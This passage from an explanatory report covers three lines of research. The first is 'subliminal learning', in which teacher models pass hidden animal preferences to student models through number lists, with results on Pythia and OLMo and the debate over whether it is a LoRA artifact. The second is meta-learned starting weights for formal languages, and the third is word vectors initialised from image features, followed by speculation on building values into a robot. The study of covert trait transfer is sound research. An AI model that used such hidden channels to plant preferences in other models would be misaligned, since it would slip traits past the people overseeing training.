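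| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred even between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, and far more often than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't necessary for transfer. It clearly helped in Pythia, though, which suggests that some trace of the random starting weights lasted through 143,000 steps of pretraining. The medians leave out every run that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect across all runs is smaller than the medians.

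The OLMo models, a second family, don't show the same ranking. Sharing only the starting weights was no better than sharing neither the weights nor the training text, and sharing the training text was slightly better than both. The comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because the OLMo models differed in the text itself, while the Pythia models differed only in the order of the text. Training on different text may remove traces of the starting weights that survive a change of order, but the experiment can't confirm this.

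Using the same starting weights and data order doesn't guarantee the same model. Tang and colleagues retrained one Pythia model with both unchanged, but on 8 chips instead of the original 32. Tiny numerical differences can build up over a long training run. Transfer between the original and the retrained model was only about as strong as between models trained from the same starting weights with different data orders.

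Transfer also grew during pretraining. Early in pretraining, teachers passed little on to students, even though their weights had had less time to move away from the start. If the shared random starting weights alone carried the preference, transfer should have been strongest in these early models. The models apparently had to learn something before the effect could become strong. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed at different times.

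The part of the training data that carries the preference also seems to vary. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that only matched how often each number had appeared first in a list. The random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In another version of the experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Preferences then also passed between models with different starting weights, and sharing starting weights gave no consistent advantage.

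### Is the effect an artifact?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that LoRA produces the effect. They varied the rank of the additions, which limits how complicated they can be. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank depended on the animal, and in one model it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

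Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in about 50% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but in about 13% when the test had no system prompt. A preference that mostly disappears when the prompt changes hardly counts as a value under this report's definition.

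Tang and colleagues also got no transfer when they trained all of a student's weights with a variant of Adam, at any of eight learning rates. With plain gradient descent, the preference transferred, though less strongly than with LoRA. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, and "artifact" is too strong a word if it means that it does. Nief and colleagues are still right that the effect is fragile. The students that acquired a preference through full training also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

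### Preparing weights to learn certain things

Random starting weights contain no information that a designer chose. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to supply some. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. Their method repeats these steps:

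1. Draw a language from a program that produces simple languages more often than complicated ones.
2. Train a copy of the network briefly, on between 10 and 200 strings from that language.
3. Measure the copy's loss on other strings from the same language, and adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would do better after the same brief training.

They did this with 25,000 languages. Ordinary training minimises the loss of the network itself, but this method looks for starting weights from which a network can learn quickly:

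best start = the weights with the lowest average loss *after* brief training on each language

McCoy and Griffiths reported that the prepared network could learn new languages from a few examples, about as well as a program that explicitly prefers simple rules. When they trained a network on the same 25,000 languages mixed together, it did substantially worse. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same method to learning concepts, to give the network an inductive bias that matches one the researchers have written down.

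In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) doubt that the network acquires a general preference for simplicity. They found that preparing it with a single formal language was sometimes enough, which would be surprising if it were learning that preference from thousands of languages. They think it learns useful mechanisms, such as a way to count.

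Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, add that a preference for simple rules would have to keep influencing the network as it learns. The prepared weights only give the network a good starting point, and the later training uses an ordinary loss with no term for simplicity. McCoy and Griffiths stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues let it continue, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings. They report this for all 56 test languages, though it was much less visible where most of the test strings had already appeared in training.

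Another criticism in the comment is that the original measure of success covered only the 25 most common strings. After training on 1,000 strings of As and Bs, the network scored perfectly on that measure. But it could correctly predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, or up to 45 after training on 100,000 strings. A learner that had found the rule would succeed with any number of As. The architecture can represent the necessary counter, so the failure comes from what the network learned.

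### Giving words a meaning before training

In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) set the starting values for a much smaller part of a network. A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors normally start at random. Bylinina ran over half a million labelled regions of photographs through an image network trained without any text and averaged the results for each word, so the vector for "banana" started as a summary of what bananas look like. Words with no pictures kept random vectors. She then trained the model on about 10 million words of text, ten times over, and compared it with a model whose vectors had all started at random.

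A test of colour, material, size and shape gave both models pairs of sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". The prepared model led after its first million words and stayed ahead. Its final lead was 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 percentage points for three random seeds. On most tests of grammar and general knowledge, preparation made no consistent difference.

The gain also appeared for words without prepared vectors. Among words of similar frequency, Bylinina found that pairs with prepared nouns gained 1.2 points and pairs without them gained 1.0. Without this control, the gain looked larger for prepared words, which were also more common. The comparison is less clean because many nouns counted as unprepared contained a prepared token. To test this further, she generated pictures for another 1,155 words. This brought no further gain, but the resulting vectors were nearly identical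 to each other, so the result is weak evidence.

By the end of training, the prepared vectors pointed in almost entirely new directions, and their average similarity to their starting values had fallen from 1 to about 0.15. But some of the relations among them survived. Words that had started with similar vectors because they looked alike still tended to be closer than in the comparison model, which had started at random. The correlation between the vectors' final similarities and the words' visual similarities was 0.31, compared with 0.10 in the comparison model.

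Bylinina trained with a variant of Adam and a mild pull on the weights towards 0, methods that erased nearly all the influence of scale in the image networks. Her result is consistent with the image-network result because she had rescaled the prepared vectors to match the random ones, so the two models' vectors differed in arrangement but not in size. Training can apparently remove a difference in scale while keeping part of a difference in arrangement.

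The vocabulary is also a small exception to Turner's argument that nobody knows in advance where a network will store a concept, because a designer knows which vector belongs to the word "person". But if that vector changes as much as Bylinina's did, a fixed goal defined by it would soon refer to something else.

### Could a designer prepare values?

McCoy and Griffiths and Bylinina worked on the rules of artificial languages and the properties of objects, not on values. The nearest evidence about values comes from alignment pretraining, where a base model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept most of its advantage through post-training. The model's initial state before post-training came from ordinary training on chosen text.

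To use McCoy and Griffiths's method on the household robot, designers would need an equivalent of the 25,000 languages. They could simulate thousands of homes, train a copy of the robot briefly in each, and adjust the starting weights until new copies became gentle after very little experience. They would again need a good measure of gentleness. The starting weights would then contain what the robot had learned in the simulations. The designers would also have to check that the robot stayed gentle after years in a real home, since the prepared language network did well after brief training but got worse when training continued.
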